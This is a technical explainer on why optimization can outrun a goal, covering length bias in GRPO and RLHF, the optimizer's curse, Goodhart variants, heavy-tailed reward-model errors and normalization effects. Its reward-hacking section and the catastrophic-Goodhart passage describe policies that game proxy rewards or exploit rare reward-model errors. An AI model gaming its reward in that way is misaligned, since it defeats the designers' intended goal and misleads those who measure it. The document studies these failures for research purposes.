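# When over-optimization comes from the optimizer rather than the objective

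## Objectives, optimizers and the errors each can add

Over-optimization is a common failure in machine learning in which further optimization keeps raising a system's measured score while progress toward the designers' goal stalls or reverses. The cause can be the reward or the procedure that optimizes it. Explanations usually start with the reward, which the designers wrote down or trained a model to produce. It only approximates their goal, and optimization widens the difference. The procedure can add errors of its own because it works from limited samples, its update rules are approximate, and it usually stops short of the best available answer. Any of these can produce bad behaviour that the reward does not incentivize.

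A language model's answers can grow longer over a training run without getting better. One possible cause is that the reward gives higher scores to long answers. Another is that the reward does not depend on length, but the update rule penalizes long wrong answers too little. Researchers have documented both causes.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models were the main reason answers grew longer during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. Earlier work had largely dismissed the growth in length as an artifact of the training algorithm. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, training took the average answer from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230, and the reward model's scores had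 a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the WebGPT reward gain remained in this comparison, while 27% and 53% remained on two other datasets. They also altered the algorithm in several ways, and answers still came out longer than before training.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that answers grew longer under a reward with no term for length. An answer earned 1 if it contained the correct final result and 0 otherwise. The update rule, GRPO, divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short one. When the researchers removed that division and one other normalization without changing the reward, wrong answers became substantially shorter. The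 size of the effect is in dispute. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as minor under GRPO, where correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within a step, and larger under a related method called GSPO. A plot of answer length alone would not have shown whether the reward or the update rule caused the lengthening.

### From the goal to the output

A series of steps separates what designers want from what they get. The table shows these steps for a run that trains a model on mathematics problems.

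| Link | What it is | In the mathematics run | How it can depart from the link before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the designers want, written down or not | Correct, readable solutions | |
| Specified reward | The scoring rule given to the optimizer | 1 for a correct final result, otherwise 0 | Bad reasoning with a lucky result earns 1 |
| Surrogate objective | What the update rule climbs on average | The reward, reweighted by answer length | Long wrong answers lose too little |
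| Finite-sample estimate | The surrogate as measured on the samples drawn | An average over one batch of answers | A weak habit looks good by luck |
| Output found | What the procedure returns when it stops | The final model | Training settles on something worse than the best |

The step from intended goal to specified reward is *objective-side*, and all later steps are *optimizer-side*. An optimizer-side error is any departure from the specified reward that comes from sampling, estimation, update rules or search. Singhal and colleagues list one requirement on each side for RLHF to succeed. The reward model has to match human preferences, and the algorithm has to maximize the reward without straying too far from a sensible starting point. They trace the error in their own case to the reward.

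A survey by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, draws a similar line in a slightly different place. It begins from the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, τ for a sampled output and R for its reward. Failures then fall on a "trajectory side", which concerns how outputs enter the update, or a "reward side", which concerns the signal that weights them. Shen and colleagues put the conversion of rewards into update weights on the reward side. In the chain above it belongs to the optimizer, because it leaves the scoring rule as it was.

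### The main optimization methods

**Best-of-n** draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It can apply a great deal of optimization pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used n as high as 60,000. The model's weights stay fixed, so there is no update rule to introduce bias.

**Policy gradient** methods change the model itself (the *policy*, in the field's vocabulary). They sample answers, score them, and shift the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update is an average of

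$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

that is, the direction that makes answer y more probable, multiplied by its reward. Over enough samples this average points uphill on the expected reward. The plain version is therefore noisy but unbiased, and bias enters with the refinements that make it practical.

The **advantage** is one such refinement, and it is harmless in its pure form. If every answer scores between 90 and 100, raw rewards push all of them up, and noise obscures the useful differences. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the model's average reward on that prompt, and weight the update by the remainder, which is the advantage. Shen and colleagues show that this leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer. The probabilities of all answers must sum to one, so a constant push on every answer cancels out.

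**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

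**Clipping** limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Generating answers is slow, so trainers often take several steps on one batch, and the model drifts from the version that produced the samples. Clipping is the standard remedy and comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO). It compares a token's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes the result as an implicit trust region around the old model.

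A **KL penalty** subtracts from the objective an amount that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers close to the kind the reward model learned from, where the reward model is most reliable. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes the penalty in its GRPO formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues leave it out because a rule that checks final answers does not lose accuracy as the model changes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves it out because two models did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

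Here, "surrogate objective" means whatever the update rule climbs on average, intended or not. A KL penalty makes it differ from the specified reward on purpose, so a difference between the two is not always a mistake. The term is also used more narrowly for PPO's clipped formula and, by some authors, more loosely for the reward model.

### What counts as reward hacking

The standard account of over-optimization blames the specified reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal definition: reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true one. The proxy is the specified reward, and the true reward stands for the intended goal. They call the two *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ comes out in opposite orders:

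$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but whose proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. The proxy is hackable because switching from the two rooms to the attic raises the proxy reward but leaves the owner worse off. Few proxies are unhackable. If policies can choose randomly among actions, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one gives every policy the same value.

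Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that this standard is too strict to pick out the proxies people actually use. They instead require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. On their definition, hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy earned. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a different point, that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not settle whether a policy trained on it will do well or badly. Hackability is a property of the two rewards, but whether hacking happens in a given run also depends on the optimizer.

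Reward hacking (or *specification gaming*) usually means getting a high specified reward in a way that defeats the intended goal. A system that behaves badly when behaving well would have gotten it a higher reward has failed at optimization, even if its behavior looks identical to reward hacking.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives a clean example from a tool for teaching undergraduates. An agent on a five-by-five grid starts in one corner and is meant to reach the opposite one, where the reward is +10. Two pits end the episode, normally with a reward of −10. Jueng changed the reward for the pits to +5 and trained the agent with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each action is worth. The agent ended in a pit in all ten runs.

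The agent is failing to maximize the edited reward here, although Jueng at first took the behavior for reward hacking. The grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, and with the pit reward at +5 that policy still walks to the goal. That route is worth 6.38 from the start (later rewards count for slightly less), against about 4.0 for a pit. The pits are closer and end the episode, so the agent seldom got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. When Jueng raised the pit reward to +20, the best policy did head for a pit, and so did the agent, again in all ten runs. The best policy switches from the goal to a pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Above that value, an agent that heads for a pit is correctly maximizing a bad reward.

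The reward is partly at fault at +5. With the original penalty in place, the same algorithm finds the goal, so the edit created the trap and weak exploration kept the agent in it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies another mixed case, in which an automatic checker wrongly accepts some answers, and derives conditions under which updates favour these hacked answers over correct ones that receive the same reward. The loophole is an error in the objective, but the preference among equally rewarded answers comes from the update rule.

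People often don't distinguish errors in the objective from errors in the optimizer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as the exploitation of a loophole in the reward function. But one of its examples is a policy that picks actions missing from its training data because the critic overestimates them. The critic is part of the optimizer, and the reward function in that example may be sound.

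Skalse and colleagues define "optimising" more carefully than many who cite them. They mean any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches an optimum, and they note that some well-known examples of reward hacking are not optimal under the proxy. Their formal definition therefore does not require the policy with the highest proxy reward to be a bad one. To show that it is bad in a particular case, someone has to find that policy, or at least one that scores higher on the proxy than the policy already found.

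### Two gaps, and what they leave out

Suppose a procedure has picked a winner: a prompt, an answer or a saved version of a model. Let S be the score that won it the place, F its expected score on fresh samples under the same scoring rule, and V its value under the intended goal, on the same scale. Then

$$S - V = (S - F) + (F - V).$$

The first bracket is the *selection gap* and the second is the *specification gap*. Either can be negative. The equation is plain arithmetic, so it holds for any winner. It is useful because the two gaps require different measurements.

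Measuring the selection gap requires only new samples. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of test items. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The test and held-out items were graded the same way, so the excess came from selecting rewrites whose high scores were partly luck, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. A check on 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but noise still left single estimates off by about 6 points.

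The specification gap is harder to measure because it requires a *gold score*, a trusted stand-in for the intended goal. Gao and colleagues built an artificial one. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. They had to shift and rescale the scores before comparing them, since the difference between two scores on unrelated scales is meaningless.

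Both gaps describe the winner that the procedure found, so neither directly measures a biased update rule or a failed search. The equation has no term for better candidates that the procedure missed, so a run can end with S, F and V all equal and still fall far below what was achievable under the reward.

The equation can even mislead. In Jueng's +5 case, we can treat the original grid, with its penalty of 10, as the intended goal. The agent's walk into a pit scores 4.0 under the edited reward and about −8.9 under the original. Nothing in the grid is random, so running the trained agent again gives the same 4.0 under the edited reward. The selection gap is therefore zero, and the specification gap is 12.9. Reading these gaps as a diagnosis would blame the edited reward for the whole failure, even though that reward ranked the goal above the pit.

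Only the shortfall between what the agent could have earned under the edited reward and what it actually earned measures the optimizer's share. Here that is 6.38 minus 4.0, or about 2.4. Measuring such a shortfall requires holding the reward fixed and changing the optimizer. On a small grid, the second optimizer can be an exact calculation. For language models, it is usually another imperfect method, such as the corrected update rule of Liu, Chen and colleagues. The comparison then gives a lower bound on the shortfall, since both methods may have missed something better.

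### Where a learned reward model belongs

Reward models blur the chain's division between objective and optimizer. A reward model is itself an estimate, fitted to a finite set of human comparisons, and a different set would have produced a model with different mistakes. For the pipeline as a whole, then, its error is a sampling error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes this view and argues that, because the proxy comes from M comparisons, the point at which further optimization starts to do harm must depend on M. The experiments of Gao and colleagues are consistent with this, since more comparison data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization.

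Once trained, a reward model serves as a fixed objective for the language model and gives the same answer the same score every time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how the objective is first estimated from data and then becomes a target for optimization. Even if the reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons it learned from, the language model will still move towards answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in those comparisons.

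The mathematics does not settle which side this error belongs on. Gao and colleagues give a toy model in which the proxy score equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z. With normally distributed quantities, each extra point of proxy score brings on average only

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

of a point of gold. The same fraction applies if Z is the luck of a small test set and if Z is a permanent quirk of a reward model. What differs is whether anyone can draw Z again.

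That suggests calling an error optimizer-side if new prompts, test items, sampled answers or random seeds could change it while the scoring rule stays fixed. If none of them could, the error is objective-side. A finished reward model's mistakes are therefore objective-side, whatever their origin, and fall in the specification gap. A critic's mistakes are optimizer-side, because one can fit a new critic to new data without changing the reward.

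The convention does not always match established names. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model chooses a treatment and also forecasts its benefit. The forecast is far too high even though the model is accurate on average and the historical data come from random assignment. The chosen treatment lies where data are sparse and the model is wrong, and its actual benefit is zero. The paper calls this a winner's curse, but splitting the sample does not fix it, and if the model's forecast is the scoring rule, the error belongs to the objective under this convention.

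Whether an error is attributed to the optimizer or the objective depends on how the scoring rule is stated. In Hu and Tang's loops, the natural reading of the rule is "accuracy on questions of this kind", with the 16 items as a sample, so the inflation of 13 to 20 points comes from the optimizer. If the rule were "accuracy on these 16 items", the same inflation would be a flaw in the objective. Retraining a reward model partway through a run also affects this classification, because it changes the specified reward, and scores from before and after then follow different rules.

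## Theory: choosing the best of many noisy estimates

When several noisy estimates are each right on average, the highest of them is still too high on average. The option with the highest estimate is probably better than most, but its estimate probably also contains an error in its favor. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper. Noise in the estimates and picking the highest are enough to cause it, even if the scoring rule has no flaw and the search works correctly.

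The first example in "The Optimizer's Curse" (Smith and Winkler, 2006) has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

The general argument, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) walks through, is short. Write s for an option's estimate and q for its true value. Let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so $s_c \ge s_b$, and it cannot be better than the best, so $q_c \le q_b$. Subtracting gives

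$$s_c - q_c \;\ge\; s_b - q_b.$$

The noise does not affect which option is b, so with unbiased estimates the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the chooser's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if noise never changes which option wins. The argument does not require independent errors or a particular distribution.

Averaging over many choices does not remove the bias that comes from picking the highest estimate. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, considers decision trees in which someone picks between two actions in each of many situations and then averages the results to value the whole tree. If the two actions are always equally good and the estimates have unit noise, the chosen action looks 0.56 better than it is on average, and averaging over a thousand choices leaves the same bias. Gelman stresses that the naive valuation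 is wrong even though the decisions may be fine. Q-learning also alternates maximizing and averaging, and a variant called double Q-learning counters the bias by choosing actions with one set of estimates and evaluating them with another.

### How far to discount the winner

Now suppose that 16 candidate prompts differ in quality. Their true qualities have mean 0 and variance 1, and a test measures each with independent noise that also has variance 1. The measured scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

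Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner is therefore worth about 1.25. More generally, let the qualities have mean m and variance τ², and let the noise have variance σ². The best prediction of quality from score is a straight line with slope Cov(q, s)/Var(s). Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance is just τ², and

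$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m).$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. It pulls every score towards the group average, more strongly when the noise is larger. Gao and colleagues derived the same fraction for a proxy reward with independent error.

Smith and Winkler recommend applying the correction before choosing. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their method, which is to put a prior distribution on the true values, update it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and rank the options by their posterior means. Posterior means remain unbiased after selection because each one is already the average true value given all the estimates. Those estimates also determine the winner, so learning that an option won adds no information.

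One way to set the prior is hierarchical modelling, which estimates it from the options' scores. If the 16 scores have a variance of about 2, and repeated tests put the noise variance at 1, then the remaining variance of about 1 is real variation in quality. However, 16 scores give only a rough estimate of the variance, and a prior that is too wide removes only part of the curse.

When all options share the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change the ranking, so the highest score is still the best pick. When the noise is unequal, shrinkage also changes the ranking and can improve the pick. Suppose eight of the 16 prompts have noise variance 1 and the other eight have noise variance 4, perhaps because they ran on fewer test items. The noisier prompts are no better on average, but one of them gets the top score about 76% of the time. The top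 score averages 3.4, while the true value of the prompt that gets it averages only 0.87. Ranking by posterior means divides the scores in the first group by 2 and those in the second by 5. The winner then comes from the less noisy group 76% of the time, and its true value averages 1.07.

### Disappointment and wrong choices

An inflated estimate and a wrong choice are different losses, and Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate them for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the winner. In the notation used here, their identity is

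$$\underbrace{s_c - q_c}_{\text{disappointment}} = \underbrace{(s_c - q_b)}_{\text{excess over the best}} + \underbrace{(q_b - q_c)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

Regret is the value lost by not picking the best option. With 16 prompts and equal noise, the best prompt has a true value of 1.77 on average. The winning score exceeds that value by an average of 0.73, and the chosen prompt's true value falls short of it by 0.52, which is the regret. These two gaps add up to the disappointment of 1.25.

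The distinction helps make sense of *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced most of the disappointment figures in the original paper after a reader found an error in the simulation. The figures are for three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, again with unit noise.

| Distance between options | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best |
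|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is thus larger than the 2006 paper suggested, and it shrinks more slowly as the options move apart. At a distance of 1, the original figure of 0.22 matches the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the *best* option's true value. It leaves out the regret of 0.32, which is the gap between the best option's true value and the winner's.

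A correction that suits one of these losses may not suit another. In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected averages limited regret best, since they use all the data to choose. Cross-fitting chooses on one part of the data and evaluates on another, then swaps the parts. It was best for forecasting how the winner would perform, unless the treatments differed a lot, in which case uncorrected averages were again best.

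Correcting the forecast cannot turn a bad choice into a good one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) make this point about rules for assigning treatments to individuals in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. They propose choosing the rule partly for its chance of showing a statistically significant gain on held-out data. In their analysis, the rule most likely to show such a gain stays close to existing practice and offers a small improvement with high confidence.

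The selection gap therefore measures disappointment but not regret. Fresh scores for the winner can show that it is worth 1.25 rather than 2.50, but not that another prompt was worth 1.77.

### Auctions and Goodhart's law

The *winner's curse* in auctions is older than the optimizer's curse. Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Drilling rights are worth about the same to every bidder, but each company makes its own estimate of how much oil is there, and the company that overestimates most tends to win. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will probably be below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

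In an auction, by contrast, the estimates belong to rival bidders, and the bidding selects among them. The statistics are the same, and Bastani and colleagues treat both curses as cases of regression to the mean. A bidder who offers less than their estimate suggests, because winning would suggest the estimate was too high, is applying a form of shrinkage.

The effect also appears in discussions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms and calls the most basic one *regressional Goodhart*. In its model, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. According to the paper, this form "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. The paper distinguishes it from *extremal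 Goodhart*, in which selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law. Height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, so the tallest candidate will seldom be the best player. But if a seven-foot player is still better on average than a shorter one, height is as good a guide at the top of the range as elsewhere. In that case, the error arises because height was an imperfect measure to begin with, and selecting for it has not made it a worse one.

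The objection is reasonable, because noise of this kind does not by itself produce over-optimization. With 1,000 prompts instead of 16, the winner's average score rises from 2.50 to about 4.58 and its true value rises from 1.25 to 2.29, so the winner is better even though its score exaggerates its true value by more. The true value stalls or falls only if something else is wrong, such as noise that varies with quality or errors with an unusually heavy tail.

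Researchers also disagree about whether the effect comes from the objective or the optimizer. Manheim and Garrabrant describe it as a difference between the proxy and the goal, which points to the objective, while Smith and Winkler describe it as an error in estimating each option's value, which points to the optimizer. The algebra fits both descriptions. By the convention given earlier, the 16-prompt winner's excess of 1.25 is a selection gap if a retest would produce new noise, and a specification gap if the noise is a fixed quirk of the scorer. Shrinkage is correct in both cases, but the information it requires is harder to get in the second. Repeating a test shows how large its chance errors are, but measuring a scorer's permanent errors requires comparing its scores with trusted judgements.

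Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term *Goodhart's curse*. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* explains it as the tendency of any search for a high proxy value to find places where the proxy exceeds the true value, whether because the estimate is noisy or because the goal is badly specified. The term is a fair warning but poor for diagnosis, because it combines two problems that need different fixes. More data reduces estimation errors but doesn't correct a badly specified goal.

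*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* separates the mechanisms into levels. The first is regression to the mean, in which selecting for a high value of an unbiased proxy favours overestimates. In the paper's simple example, value and error are independent and have equal variance, and choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best policy. In one example of the second level, the proxy takes whole-number values from 0 to 1,000, and the true value is the remainder when the proxy is divided by 1,000. The two are equal except when the proxy is 1,000, so choosing the highest proxy value gives a true value of 0.

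### When the error has a heavy tail

An option can get a very high score from high quality plus a large error, or from ordinary quality plus an enormous error. Which is more likely depends on the shape of the error's distribution. If quality and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 than from a quality of 0 and an error of 10, because the normal density falls so steeply. If quality is still normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the second combination is more than ten thousand times as likely as the first.

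In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turn this into theorems. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They assume that error and quality are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these assumptions, as the cut-off for selection rises, the average quality of the options above it returns to the average quality of all options, so very strong selection achieves no more than picking at random. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality above the cut-off instead grows without bound.

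A KL penalty does not rule this out. Suppose the base model's outputs have errors above t with probability 1/t³, so that an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion outputs. A new policy could produce such outputs once in a thousand and otherwise behave like the base model. Errors above 10,000 average 15,000, so the average reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02, compared with about 1.8 for choosing the best of 16 outputs. If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the reward rises by the same amount and the divergence is only 0.0003. In both cases, nearly all outputs are still typical of the base model, so their quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed. They do not show that training would find them, and they consider it more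 likely that both reward and divergence would grow.

The KL result concerns errors in the reward itself. A policy can exploit an extreme error only if the same output receives that error every time it is scored. Heavy-tailed noise in a single round of scoring could still decide which option wins, but rescoring the winner would reveal that its score was inflated.

Even unbiased, light-tailed error can cause over-optimization if it depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal. Options with quality between −1 and 1 receive normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others have no noise, so the score is unbiased at every level of quality. The average quality of options that score above 1 is 0.74, but for options that score above 4 it is 0.32, because almost all of them are mediocre options with lucky errors. The paper gives the limit of this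 average as 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because options with quality near 1 need slightly less luck than the other noisy options. Average quality still stays bounded, as the paper concludes, when it could have grown indefinitely.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the other, a smaller model, scored random text. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling rated exceptionally highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. A catastrophe driven by heavy tails therefore looks unlikely for these two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw gold scores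 fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest this happened because error and quality are not independent.

### Errors that survive sample splitting

The usual safeguard against the winner's curse is to choose an option using one half of the data and evaluate it on the other. This works if the evaluation is unbiased for whichever option was chosen. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows how this safeguard fails when the evaluation relies on a fitted model.

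In this construction, the true benefit of a dose between 0 and 1 rises in a straight line to a peak just short of the maximum dose, for example 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero. Past doses were random, the outcomes contain no noise, and the supply of data is unlimited. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin and gets a slope of 99.5. The line explains 96% of the variance in past outcomes because it is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range. But if the analyst uses it to choose the best dose, the choice will be 1, where the forecast benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is zero.

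In general, with a peak of height $y_{\max}$ at dose $1-\epsilon$, the false promise and the model's average squared error on past data are

$$\text{false promise} = \frac{(2-\epsilon)\,y_{\max}}{2}, \qquad \text{squared error} \le \frac{\epsilon\, y_{\max}^2}{3}.$$

With a higher peak and a narrower final drop, the line's overestimate at a dose of 1 can grow without limit while its error on past data shrinks towards zero. Splitting the sample removes only errors that differ between the halves. It does not help here because both halves produce the same line, and the error comes from fitting a straight line to a nonlinear relationship. Actual outcomes at a dose of 1 would reveal the problem immediately.

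In a second constructed example, the model has the correct form, and its bias comes from regularization, a penalty that keeps coefficients small. A refugee's job prospects depend on a personal trait and not on location, but nearly all past refugees went to the same place. The penalty splits the trait's effect evenly between the trait and its combination with that location. On every large sample, the model then predicts that people with low values of the trait would do better elsewhere. The penalty is a form of shrinkage, so shrinkage can cure a winner's curse but can also create one when the prior behind it does not match the facts.

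Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the gain, 53 used a model to evaluate the result, and 35 of those used the same model they had used to choose the decision.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* also simulates refugee resettlement in a world where no way of matching people to 43 locations can change the overall employment rate. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees still forecast gains of around 60% from optimized matching. Published studies had used similar methods on real resettlement data and reported gains of 22–75%. The simulation shows that the method would have reported large gains whether or not they were real, but it does not show that the published gains were false. After seeing the criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates that do not depend on a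 model of outcomes, and these supported the benefits of matching.

Evaluating with models retrained on resampled data removed most of the false gain for one type of random forest and part of it for boosted decision trees. It removed none for a penalized regression, because each retrained version had the same misfit as the original.

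## Theory: what policy-gradient updates climb in practice

Policy-gradient training doesn't pick a winner from a fixed list. It changes the model in small steps, so an error in the update rule can move the model in a direction that the reward gives no reason to go. Take one prompt with G sampled answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The exact gradient of the expected reward is

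$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-b)\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of answer i in tokens and b is a baseline that does not depend on the answer. On the first step of a new batch, and without a KL penalty, the GRPO update is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{R_i-\bar R}{|o_i|\,\operatorname{std}(R)}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}).$$

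GRPO adds two divisions, one by answer length and one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its baseline, the group mean $\bar R$, includes the answer's own reward, but this only shrinks the average update. The other G − 1 rewards are independent of the answer, so their contributions average to zero, while the answer's own reward removes 1/G of the gradient. In groups of eight, the average update with this baseline is 7/8 of the exact gradient and points in the same direction. Clipping adds errors on later steps, and mismatches between the sampling and training software add errors in large systems.

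### Dividing by length

If a quarter of the answers to a prompt are correct and we ignore the standard deviation, the exact gradient gives every token of a wrong answer a weight of −0.25. Dividing by length changes that weight to −0.0025 in a 100-token answer and −0.00025 in a 1,000-token answer.

On average, dividing by the answer's length |o| gives the update an exact method would make if each answer earned (R − b)/|o| instead of R. Under this reward, a correct answer earns more if it is short, and a wrong answer loses less if it is long. The table shows a model that gives three kinds of answer to one prompt.

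| Answer | Share of samples | Weight in the exact gradient | Weight after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 25% | 0.75 | 0.00375 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 50% | −0.25 | −0.0025 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 25% | −0.25 | −0.00025 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.000375 |

In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, the exact gradient makes the long wrong answer less likely because that answer is below average. After the division it is above average, so the update makes it more likely even though it earns no reward.

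Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with questions from high-school mathematics competitions. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, their version without the two divisions. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising, so the bias does not explain all of the growth. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's answers kept getting longer. Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

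The same bias appears in PPO code, even though PPO's formula doesn't divide by length. Liu and colleagues found that all five popular open-source implementations they checked divide by length, and some did so before GRPO existed. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a fixed-length context, so dividing by length only changes the scale.

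### Dividing by the standard deviation

If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, the exact gradient climbs p. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove that with rewards of 0 or 1 and very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes the update climb

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead. The proof follows from the chain rule. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division multiplies the gradient of p by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of the expression above.

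Since $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rises with p, training on a single prompt would still push its success rate up. But when prompts compete, an update can increase the transformed objective while lowering average accuracy. For example, an update might raise the success rate on an easy prompt from 98% to 99% and lower it on another from 50% to 48%. Average accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but the transformed objective gains 0.083 on the easy prompt and loses 0.040 on the other, so it increases overall.

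The distortion is milder in groups of realistic size. At a success rate of 10%, the multiplier is 3.3 for very large groups but averages about 2.3 for groups of eight. At 50%, the values are 2 and about 1.9. As the success rate approaches zero, the multiplier for groups of eight approaches √7, or about 2.6, while the formula for large groups grows without limit.

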